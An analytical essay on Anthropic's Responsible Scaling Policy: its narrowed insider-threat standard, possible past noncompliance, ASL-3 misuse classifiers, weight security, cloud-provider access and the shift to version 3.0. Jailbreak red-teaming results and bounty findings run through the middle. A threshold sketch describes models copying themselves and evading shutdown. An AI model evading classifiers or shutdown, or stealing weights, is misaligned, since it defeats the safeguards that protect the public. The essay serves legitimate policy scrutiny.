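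Anthropic's reason is also hard to reconcile with its decision to require the ASL-3 security standard at AI R&D-4. It would be odd to require a standard against theft if theft hardly matters at that threshold. But if theft matters enough to justify stopping criminal gangs, Anthropic needed to explain why it would matter less when an engineer steals the same weights.

Greenblatt's strongest point is that safeguards introduced at one threshold must be adequate until the next, so they have to suit the most capable model that could fall between the two. For AI research, the next threshold in version 2.2 is AI R&D-5, a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI systems improve. Anthropic defined this in terms of effective compute, which combines raw computing power with improvements in method. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. AI R&D-5 would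 mean fitting two such years into one, or roughly thousandfold growth (35²).

A model could therefore go well beyond replacing junior researchers and still need only ASL-3 security, which does not have to stop anyone who can request access. Greenblatt thought that Anthropic might not require stronger security until AI had made research roughly five times as fast, and that it might be late to notice the speed-up because it is hard to measure. He wanted ASL-4 security to start at AI R&D-4 instead.

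There is a similar gap between the CBRN thresholds. A model reaches the next one, CBRN-4, if it could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. A model just short of that would be much more dangerous than one that had just crossed CBRN-3. The changelog's reasoning treats the risk throughout ASL-3 as the same as on the day the standard comes into force.

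Anthropic could amend its policy again before a model gets that far, and it promised in the footnote to keep improving its protections against insiders. But the new promise is tied to unspecified "higher security levels", whereas the old one named ASL-4. The gap soon became a practical concern. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule the threshold out with confidence.

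### Hackers who use an employee's access

Version 2.2 kept organised criminals in scope. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against them without also being protected against its own staff, because hackers typically break in by taking over an employee's account and using its access. If several hundred people could request access to the weights, criminals could target any of their accounts.

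The activation report supports his account of how attacks work. The first route to the weights that Anthropic considered was compromising employees' laptops and phones, for example by phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. It also considered attackers who coerce an employee into helping them. Anthropic was therefore aware that outsiders use insiders, and the footnote does not excuse it from stopping a criminal who has stolen an engineer's password, because that criminal is still an outsider.

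How far the two problems overlap depends on the defence. Requiring a colleague to approve every request for access works against both, since neither a hacker nor a dishonest engineer can get in alone. A physical security key works much better against the hacker, who is probably in another country without the key, than against the engineer, who carries it. The engineer also knows what a normal request looks like, may have a real reason to make one, and can misuse the access after a colleague has approved it in good faith. RAND noted this partial overlap at SL3.

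A company could therefore meet the new standard against most hackers while remaining exposed to its own engineers. Greenblatt's claim is too strong if it means that a company cannot stop those hackers without also being able to stop its engineers. The claim holds best when outsiders work through an insider. If a gang bribes or blackmails an engineer who has access, he will pass every check that relies on his identity. The policy requires Anthropic to stop the gang but not the engineer, and does not address what happens when they work together.

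Greenblatt also worried that the change would weaken scrutiny by employees. Those who understand security can judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under the old footnote, an engineer who thought it would be easy had found a possible breach of the policy and could report it. The new footnote takes this simplest way of showing that security falls short from the people best able to test it, because if an engineer has access himself, his own ability to steal the weights is no longer evidence that Anthropic has failed to meet its standard.

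Stopping such people would have slowed research. Asked how security could do this, Greenblatt gave two examples. A second person, chosen at random, might have to inspect in detail all the code and commands that a researcher runs on the weights. Or the company might cut its offices and data centres off from the internet. Either measure would affect the daily work of most technical staff. Avoiding that disruption is a respectable reason for a company to postpone full protection against insiders, and a more natural one than those in the changelog, which does not mention it.

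### Whether Anthropic had already broken the old rule

The timing raised a separate suspicion that Anthropic had been out of compliance with its policy before it changed the text. It arose because the policy can require ASL-3 security before Anthropic has established that a model is dangerous. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. It must then have ASL-3 security in place or promptly adopt equivalent interim measures.

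Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as precautionary because it had not determined that the model needed it. But it also said that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, which is enough to require it under the policy. The security requirement also applies before a model is released. Claude Opus 4 went on sale on 22 May, so it must have existed on 14 May, and Anthropic had presumably been testing it for some time. If Anthropic had already concluded by then that it could not rule out the threshold, the old footnote applied to the model's weights.

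Greenblatt suspected that the security measures Anthropic had ready at the time satisfied the new footnote but not the old one, because he could see no reason to lower the standard a week before the release if Anthropic already met it. If he was right, Anthropic may have been in breach from the day it reached its conclusion about the model until 14 May.

He did not claim to have shown this, and listed several ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

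- It might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up, perhaps deleting every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.
- A late security assessment, which the standard might not have required, might have revealed a weakness. Anthropic could then have used temporary measures until it amended the text.
- It might have reached its conclusion about the model only after 14 May.

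The first of these fits the policy well, since version 2.1 still allowed interim measures. The executives who approved them had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic did not commit to publishing it. If the company used interim measures in the spring of 2025, it could have complied fully without anyone outside knowing.

A little evidence is consistent with the second. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had looked at its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. But it gave no date and did not say whether the suggestions concerned insiders. Greenblatt thought a company should not depend on a last-minute assessment to find out whether it complies.

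The third possibility would be the least comfortable for Anthropic, although it would clear the company of a breach. Anthropic would have decided at most eight days before releasing the model which safeguards it needed. Under the policy, Anthropic should ideally finish testing and make that decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. Greenblatt hoped that this was not what had happened, and wrote that delaying the tests until a weaker standard was in place would be especially bad.

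He might have added the simpler possibility that Anthropic thought it already met the old standard. In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk", which is loose enough that it could have believed requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights was sufficient. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means, so if either had ruled this way, the company would have been compliant by its own rules. The amendment would then have removed a doubt about compliance. However, the changelog doesn't read like a clarification. In it, Anthropic wrote that the update "excludes" two groups, that only one narrower group had been explicitly excluded before, and that the risks do not warrant protection against either of the two.

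Anthropic lowered the requirement, as the company itself said, but it is uncertain whether it had breached the earlier one. The date of the amendment is decent evidence that Anthropic did not want to be held to the old wording once Claude Opus 4 was out, since it had revised the policy only 44 days before, on 31 March, and left the footnote unchanged. But it may have wanted to escape the rule because it had broken it, expected to break it, or found it expensive to follow, and the date doesn't show which.

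The update log omits three facts that would largely settle the matter: the date on which Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the threshold, the interim measures it used, if any, and its own assessment of its controls against the old footnote. Karnofsky and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, later cited the May amendment in reply to Habryka's charge about cloud providers. They used the new wording to show that the company complied with it, which does not establish what Anthropic had in place under the old wording.

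## What was in place when ASL-3 took effect, and whether it met the written standard

In May 2025 Anthropic published two accounts of the measures protecting Claude Opus 4. One, the activation report, covers security as well as misuse. The other, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), is a redacted version of the safeguards report its policy requires, and argues that the protections against misuse meet the deployment standard. To make that argument, Anthropic first had to decide what its criteria meant, because it had left most of them open.

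### A threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic chose ASL-3 for its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need it. It had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 but expected later models to come close to the CBRN-3 weapons threshold. It wanted to have the new protections ready early and start finding their faults. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

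Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives figures that explain the hesitation. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic left at ASL-2, scored 42 percent, plus or minus 11 points. Those who had the internet and Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13, or about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 line at 2.8 times, or 70 percent. The best estimate for Opus 4 fell below that line but the margin of error included it, so "could not rule out" is a fair description of the evidence.

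Anthropic reserved the right to return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests cleared it, but the tests never settled the matter. By February 2026, the company still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk and had not established that any model had crossed the threshold. It was nevertheless applying ASL-3 to every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Claude Opus 4. It judged those capabilities with automated tests and kept the expensive trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2.

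### What Anthropic offered for each deployment criterion

| Criterion | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Advice from biosecurity experts at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere (details kept internal) |
| Defence in depth | Refusal training, real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, a bug bounty, and vendors who watch forums and black markets |
| Red-teaming | Attacks on earlier classifiers, tests before release, the bug bounty |
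| Rapid remediation | Retraining the classifiers on variations of a newly found jailbreak |
| Monitoring | Offline monitoring, the bug bounty, the vendors |
| Trusted users | Exemptions from the classifiers for customers who pass a manual check |
| Third-party environments | The same classifiers and access rules on partners' platforms (documentation kept internal) |

The real-time classifiers matter most. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, permissible ones that touch on weapons, and clearly harmless ones. It then generated artificial examples of each and used them to train language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, to block prohibited uses. Offline monitoring can use slower and better classifiers because nobody is waiting for an answer, but it cannot stop an answer the model has already given.

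At launch, the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, one of the four kinds that CBRN-3 covers. Anthropic explained in 2026 that a pathogen could cause a pandemic, whereas a chemical attack on a catastrophic scale would probably require many smaller attacks, which give the authorities chances to notice. That order of priority is sensible, but it meant that the most important new layer was missing for the other three kinds of weapon on the day Anthropic declared the standard met. Anthropic also said that the new measures did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions.

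Anthropic used its bug bounty as evidence for four of the seven criteria. The bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour if a skilled person needed 50 hours. If people who find jailbreaks sell them or keep them instead of reporting them, Anthropic loses evidence for all four criteria. It recognised this risk and promised to watch for black-market prices higher than its rewards.

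For the monitoring criterion, the safeguards report sets no threshold for when the system's risk would fall outside the accepted range. It does list things to watch, such as leaked credentials and publicly available jailbreaks, and it commits the Responsible Scaling Officer to act within 30 days of learning about a change that weakens the report's argument.

### How Anthropic read "robust to persistent attempts"

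The deployment standard as a whole requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean guarding against every path to harm or stopping every attempt. It instead interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone build a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in them. It declined to set a numerical threshold because there are no real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons to base one on.

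Anthropic argued that criteria for fixing jailbreaks quickly would make little sense if the standard assumed that defences never failed. It also pointed out that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, so changing this was already a difficult goal. These are good arguments against requiring perfection, but they do not show that "significant obstacles" is the right reading rather than something more demanding. Anthropic both chose this reading and had to meet the standard.

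Anthropic was stricter than its written standard in one respect. The standard allowed it to count a rival's model among the tools already available to attackers, but Anthropic said in a footnote to the safeguards report that it measured harm against the tools attackers had in 2023. With that baseline, a competitor's later release of a poorly safeguarded model would not reduce the protection Anthropic's own safeguards had to provide.

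Anthropic's case also depends on how it expected an attacker to use the model. It expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work on most questions in a field and leave the answers accurate and detailed. An attacker might instead get a usable plan in one short session and carry it out alone. Anthropic provisionally left this scenario out of its main analysis. It thought the scenario less likely but was not confident. If it is wrong, a jailbreak that works for a single afternoon could be enough for such an attacker.

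"Highly effective" is also a matter of degree. In a 2026 post about jailbreaks of its model Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

### What the classifier tests found

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large test, which involved 405 invited red-teamers and an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic reports that in more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model would on most of the questions.

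Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader showed them how much of the expected detail each answer contained. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50. Even a participant who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last one.

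These results support Anthropic's claim that a universal jailbreak now took much more effort to find. They also show that getting a single answer was much easier, since hundreds of people did it. The average participant's results can understate the risk, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for others to use. Protection then depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and fixes the flaw.

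Anthropic also concluded that even successful jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points for detail, against 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Anthropic called the gap consistent, although the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on one question (4.8 against 4.4). It acknowledged that participants usually moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. The scores therefore reflect where Anthropic set the passing score more than how much a determined attacker could extract.

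The bigger limitation is that the challenge tested a different system from the one that later guarded Claude Opus 4. Its classifiers covered chemical weapons, while the deployed ones covered biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. It warned that these differences might make them less robust.

It therefore ran automated tests on the version it was about to release:

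| Test of the release version | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 harmful biology questions (about 10,000 attempts) | 99.7% |
| Effective attacks recorded in an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (older system: 93.1%) |
| Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| VCT, a test of virology knowledge | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The two low figures are not alarming, because those tests leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in them. The high figures are encouraging but limited, because they come from attacks already devised against other systems, and a real attacker would adapt to the new one. The best evidence on adaptive attacks came from bounty hunters who attacked the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the launch. They and other testers found a small number of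 potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had fixes for them. Anthropic gave no hours or success rates for this round comparable to those from the public challenge.

Anthropic had better data on repairing its safeguards. It took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, trained a new classifier on machine-written variations of the first half, and tested it on the second half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also raised more false alarms, with the rate on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

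From all this, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. Anthropic considered this acceptable because an attacker would need help throughout a long project, and because the jailbreaks would probably weaken the model. But an attacker who could save questions for the days when a jailbreak worked would only be slowed down. This estimate is the closest the safeguards report comes to quantifying "robust", but it is a forecast, and Anthropic did not promise to keep it as a limit.

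### How the deployment protections held

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak in the nine months since the launch. On this point, the outcome was better than the forecast. Its vendors had found none in private forums either, though Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the vendors had not got into the right forums. More than 100 people a month were taking part in the bug bounty, and the top reward had risen to $45,000.

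Bounty hunters and outside testers found jailbreaks privately. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped, and it did not publish how long the fixes took. The slow fixes weaken the case that it met the standard for rapid remediation, because the good result on public jailbreaks may be partly due to finders reporting jailbreaks privately and waiting for fixes.

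Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the results were not useful enough to act on. A company should be able to drop a measure that does not work, but in May 2025 Anthropic had counted offline monitoring towards three of the seven criteria, and it did not explain what would replace it under each. By the time it reported the change, it had found the earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid" and moved all its models to version 3 of its policy.

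The exemptions had also grown. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. A version of Claude for the US government ran without required classifiers on classified networks, for any authorised user with a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Until November 2025, a large organisation's exemption covered the whole organisation, after which Anthropic began granting access person by person. For the government version, Anthropic relied on official vetting and did not monitor use, although in 2025 it had said that exempt users would be subject to ongoing monitoring. A security clearance may well give equivalent assurance, as the criterion requires, but it differs in kind from the assurance Anthropic first described.

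Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in a risk report released on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

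The gap is the clearest evidence that Anthropic did not meet its written standard, though it may have been less serious than the number of exchanges suggests. The contractors were not anonymous members of the public, outside vendors had vetted them, and nearly all of their conversations presumably had nothing to do with weapons. But the criterion on trusted users required Anthropic to demonstrate that other controls gave equivalent assurance, which it could not have done for a gap it had not noticed. Anthropic had also promised in 2025 to check which of its products and platforms the classifiers covered. In February 2026, with the gap still open, it reported exemptions for the groups described above but did not mention the contractors.

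The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected the company to reveal them all, though he added the condition that it was not leaving out the worst. Outsiders learned about the gap only because Anthropic found it and chose to publish it, four months after it ended.

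### What protected the weights

Anthropic described the security side in less detail, partly because a full account would help thieves.

| Criterion | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A list of attackers and six routes to the weights, with outside review and simulated attacks |
| Security frameworks | More than 100 new controls, and 5.2 percent of employees in security or related roles |
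| Audits | Past audits of the design, industry certifications, hired attackers, a bug bounty |
| Third-party environments | A requirement that partners apply equivalent controls, including protections against insiders |

Some of the security measures closely followed the October 2024 plan, including the rule that a second person must approve temporary access to the weights. Employees' devices would run only approved software, and Anthropic also required extra review of changes to the most sensitive code. These practices are established elsewhere, and the company presented them that way.

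The staffing figure barely met the expected minimum of 5 percent, down from around 8 percent a year earlier. Anthropic may have changed how it counted, or it may have hired faster in other departments.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are so large, this makes them slow to steal. If they came to two terabytes, a thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. At a hundredth of that speed, copying them would take more than 18 days, and the security team would have that long to notice. The limit could work even against someone who had got past every other defence.

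Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they were not yet that low when ASL-3 took effect. It also planned to reduce the existing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Neither admission shows a breach, because the other controls might have been enough to meet the standard. But the published evidence is mostly a list of measures, without results that show how well they worked together. In its deployment safeguards report, Anthropic judged that theft would be "very challenging for the vast majority of attackers".

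### Whether cloud providers count as spies, insiders or neither

Habryka made the first serious public challenge to that verdict when Anthropic's partnership with Microsoft was announced. He argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy because of copies of Claude's weights on computers it does not control. Amazon, Google and, from November 2025, Microsoft offer Claude through their own cloud services, so their data centres hold the weights.

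Habryka argued from Anthropic's promise of strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", which made no exception for those of its partners. If a senior executive at one of the three companies approved a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude, and someone with that access can usually find a way to read a machine's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would have to do to prevent this, and Habryka believed that most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

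He did not think that hosting Claude this way was especially reckless. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. He complained that the policy commits Anthropic to stopping the kinds of attackers it names, whether or not they are likely to try.

Jason Clinton replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He and Karnofsky also relied on the May 2025 amendment. They read it as classing people at a cloud provider who have access to the systems that process the weights as "sophisticated insiders", whom ASL-3 security need not stop. Karnofsky cited a US government definition of insider threats to support this reading. He also doubted that the cloud providers had teams for stealing from their partners.

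Habryka replied that none of the people he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" this way. He also argued that if receiving the weights makes someone an insider, Anthropic could send the weights unencrypted to the head of a rival company, and theft by that person would fall outside the standard.

The policy's wording favours Habryka. The footnote excluding sophisticated insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and a Google executive is not an internal employee of Anthropic. The policy also has a separate criterion for partners' environments, which would be largely pointless if partners' staff were already excluded as insiders. A team acting on an executive's orders is, in the plain sense of the phrase, a corporate espionage team, so it is in scope. A data centre technician who steals the weights for himself is neither an internal employee nor a corporate espionage team.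 Anthropic's requirement that partners guard against insiders is aimed at people like him, but it offers little protection against the executives who run those safeguards.

Karnofsky said he had meant that people with authorised access to the weights were out of scope. Habryka pointed out that hardly anyone at a data centre has such authorisation, so most data centre staff were back in scope. Karnofsky then shifted his position, agreeing that he considered partners' employees with physical but unauthorised access to be in scope. He said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but that the judgment was not his to make and he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners.

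Another participant argued that well-built cloud systems resist their own operators, and cited Amazon's Nitro hardware, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such hardware. The review is evidence about one provider's design, but it does not show what a hostile owner of the building could do or how the other two providers compare. Habryka made a strong case that the threat was in scope, but did not establish that Anthropic's protection against it fell short. Anthropic published nothing that would show the protection was adequate.

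He proposed that Anthropic openly exempt the large cloud providers, find another word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for clearer text and also concluded that the policy had probably been too detailed.

### Weight security in the later reports

The February 2026 report did not clear up the confusion. Anthropic repeated its 2025 definition of a sophisticated insider, still listed corporate spies among the attackers it defended against, and did not explain where a cloud provider's staff belonged. It also slightly weakened its overall claim, from theft being very challenging for the "vast majority" of attackers in the 2025 report to "the majority of attackers". The missing word may mean nothing, but Anthropic had copied much of the surrounding passage unchanged.

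Additional controls required employees with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. The systems rejected sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a stolen credential would be useless on a thief's own computer. They also blocked attempts to store weights outside the protected area. The limits on outgoing data made theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which is more modest than the 2025 goal.

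Anthropic also gave a new reason for leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope. In its May 2025 changelog, it had argued that the risks did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, since a company may choose not to invest in protection it considers unnecessary. But the second supports Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the standard in 2025 because it could not meet the old one.

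*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the newest report, identifies concern about AI-assisted hacking as the main cause of changes throughout that report, including in its appendix on weight security, even though Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. A standard that names criminal gangs as attackers becomes harder to meet when AI models give those gangs better tools, even if its wording stays the same.

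## The ASL-4 standard that was promised and then replaced

ASL-3 security does not have to stop a state that targets Anthropic, or an employee who can get access to the weights. Anthropic planned to deal with both at ASL-4, the next level up, but never wrote that standard. In February 2026 it dropped numbered levels for future models and instead published a table of thresholds, plans and recommendations.

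### What Anthropic promised to define

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic made "iterative commitments". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 by the time it reached ASL-4, and so on. It didn't define every level at once because it expected that definitions written in 2023 would "almost certainly not stand the test of time".

Anthropic did not say clearly whether defining a level included defining its safeguards, but the general promise suggests that it did. The promise directly follows a remark about defining future levels "and their safety measures", and both levels that Anthropic defined immediately came with safeguards. Anthropic also explained in a footnote that an ASL is primarily a set of safety measures, like the biosafety levels on which it loosely modelled the scheme.

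Where Anthropic spelled the promise out, however, it mentioned only capabilities and tests. In its list of initial commitments, it promised to define ASL-4 "evaluations" before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Its ASL-3 requirements include defining ASL-4 capabilities and a procedure for detecting their warning signs. The ASL-4 row of its summary table contains the same two promises and leaves out safeguards.

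The rules for responding to test results set a separate deadline for the safeguards. If a model in training came close to the next level, Anthropic would pause training until it had defined that level, updated the policy and put the containment measures in place. The reading that best fits all these passages is that Anthropic had to define the ASL-4 capabilities and tests when it reached ASL-3, but did not owe the ASL-4 safeguards until a model came close to ASL-4. Someone who read only the general promise would have expected both by May 2025.

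### The 2023 sketch of ASL-4

Anthropic did publish a guess at what ASL-4 would involve, while warning that the final version would probably look very different. It had in mind models that could do at least one of three things:

- become the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons
- copy themselves and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, unless people made a focused effort to stop them
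- greatly speed up a malicious AI programme that got hold of the weights.

Stealing an ASL-4 model should be "prohibitively costly" for a state, even with help from a significant number of Anthropic's employees and from the model itself. Anthropic thought this would take better security than the strongest technology companies then had. Its examples included rooms built to intelligence agencies' standards for secret material, and confidential computing, which is hardware that shields data even during processing. Hired attackers would test the system starting from privileged internal accounts, with access like that of the employees whom Anthropic later excluded from the threats ASL-3 covers.

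Anthropic did not say whether the sketch covered only a state's ordinary operations or its top-priority ones too, so the sketch could correspond to either SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale.

On the deployment side, automated monitoring would cover all internal and external use of the model. It would look for attempts to cause harm, steal the weights or tamper with training, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown procedure. Red-teamers would have to confirm that the model could not do harm faster than the monitoring could catch it. Anthropic also wanted outside auditors to verify these measures.

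Anthropic expected the security work to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". This is hard to reconcile with iterative commitments, because a company cannot plan safeguards years ahead if it defines them only when a model is about to need them. Anthropic saw the problem and gave its early guess so that preparations could begin as soon as possible. By 2026, it thought its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, less than two years after it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. To be ready by then, Anthropic would have had to start building ASL-4 security before ASL-3 was finished, with only its early guess to work from.

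### What remained of the promise in 2025

On 31 March 2025, 52 days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic published version 2.1. In the changelog, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

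The explanation is sound but limited. A model can be close to a threshold for AI research and far from one for weapons, and the two may call for different protections. Anthropic had also delivered part of what it promised in 2023. In the same version, it added CBRN-4, a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and split its research threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. It had therefore described the capabilities likely to trigger ASL-4, at least briefly, before ASL-3 took effect.

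Under the 2023 text, an outsider could have asked Anthropic in May 2025 to show that it had a set of ASL-4 tests, but under version 2.1 the outsider could ask only whether the company had reconsidered a list. Obsolete criticised this backpedalling when Claude Opus 4 came out.

Anthropic wrote even less about the safeguards. For AI R&D-5 it required "at minimum" the ASL-4 security standard, which it described only in a parenthesis, as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. For CBRN-4 it expected to require both the security and deployment standards, and planned to explain them "in a future update". It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and in any case before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. Version 2.2 changed only the insider footnote, so these promises still stood when Anthropic activated ASL-3.

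The deadline for describing the ASL-4 safeguards had therefore moved little since 2023, and by Anthropic's account it never arrived. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached even AI R&D-4. That month, it also described weapons capabilities close to CBRN-4 as a possible advance in the next few months, not as something its models already had. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after its conclusion about Opus 4.6. It did not break its promise to describe the safeguards, because the description was not yet due.

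The missing standard mattered most for insider threats, because Anthropic had postponed stronger protection against them until the higher AI Safety Levels. It had not written a standard for any of those levels, so nobody could say what the protection would be or when it would come.

### The table that replaced the levels

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its central table lists four thresholds. Beside each one, Anthropic sets out what it expects to do whatever its competitors do, and then what it thinks every leading developer should do. It "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The safeguards in the table have hardly changed since, though two of the thresholds have. In version 3.4, the latest, it can be condensed as follows:

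| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: significant help for people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that misuse or theft will not make individuals and small teams much more dangerous, probably with precautions against opportunistic theft |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon: a substitute for scarce specialists | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | The same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND SL4 |
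| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Regular reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Security research, central logs, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering states, insiders and the AI itself, probably with security near RAND SL4 |

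Anthropic still uses ASL numbers, but only for the protections on its existing models. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that under the original scheme Anthropic would pause if it could not put a level's safeguards in place in time. The recommendations column now describes measures that would keep the risk low, but Anthropic has not promised to take them.

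Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first is a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The second reason is that nobody can foresee what will be needed, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on "what risk mitigations will be needed to achieve safety".

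The difficulty of foreseeing safeguards explains why the recommendations ask for strong arguments rather than lists of controls, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two columns. For new types of weapon, Anthropic judged that adequate security would probably mean something close to SL4, for which RAND has already published minimum measures. Yet Anthropic's own plan for that threshold promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic had a fairly good idea of the security required but was unwilling to promise it alone. Only the collective action argument can justify that choice, so the case for the weaker plan depends on how much Anthropic would lose by going further than its competitors.

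Anthropic criticized lists of controls for future levels as "overly rigid" based on its experience with ASL-3. It had written no such list for any other future level, including ASL-4.

Even the reference to SL4 is conditional, because the security a developer needs would depend on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible regime enforcing the same recommendations. If two countries joined such a regime, for example, their developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Diplomacy could therefore reduce the range of attackers a developer must defend against without any amendment to the policy.

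The recommendation for known types of weapon is weaker on theft than the standard it replaced. Anthropic wrote that a developer at this threshold will probably need precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is nearly the same language it used for ASL-2 in version 2.1. This threshold led Anthropic to activate ASL-3, but the protection against theft it now recommends to the industry is closer to ASL-2.

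Anthropic promises more for itself: its protections will stay at least as rigorous as they are today, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This promise requires no foresight, because the baseline already exists. But it sets a level of effort without guaranteeing results. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", since attackers keep adapting. Protections that meet the promise could still stop a smaller share of attacks each year.

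Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He had some sympathy for a company that does not know where all the red lines will be, but thought it was a bad sign if the company could not name any. He thought almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained.

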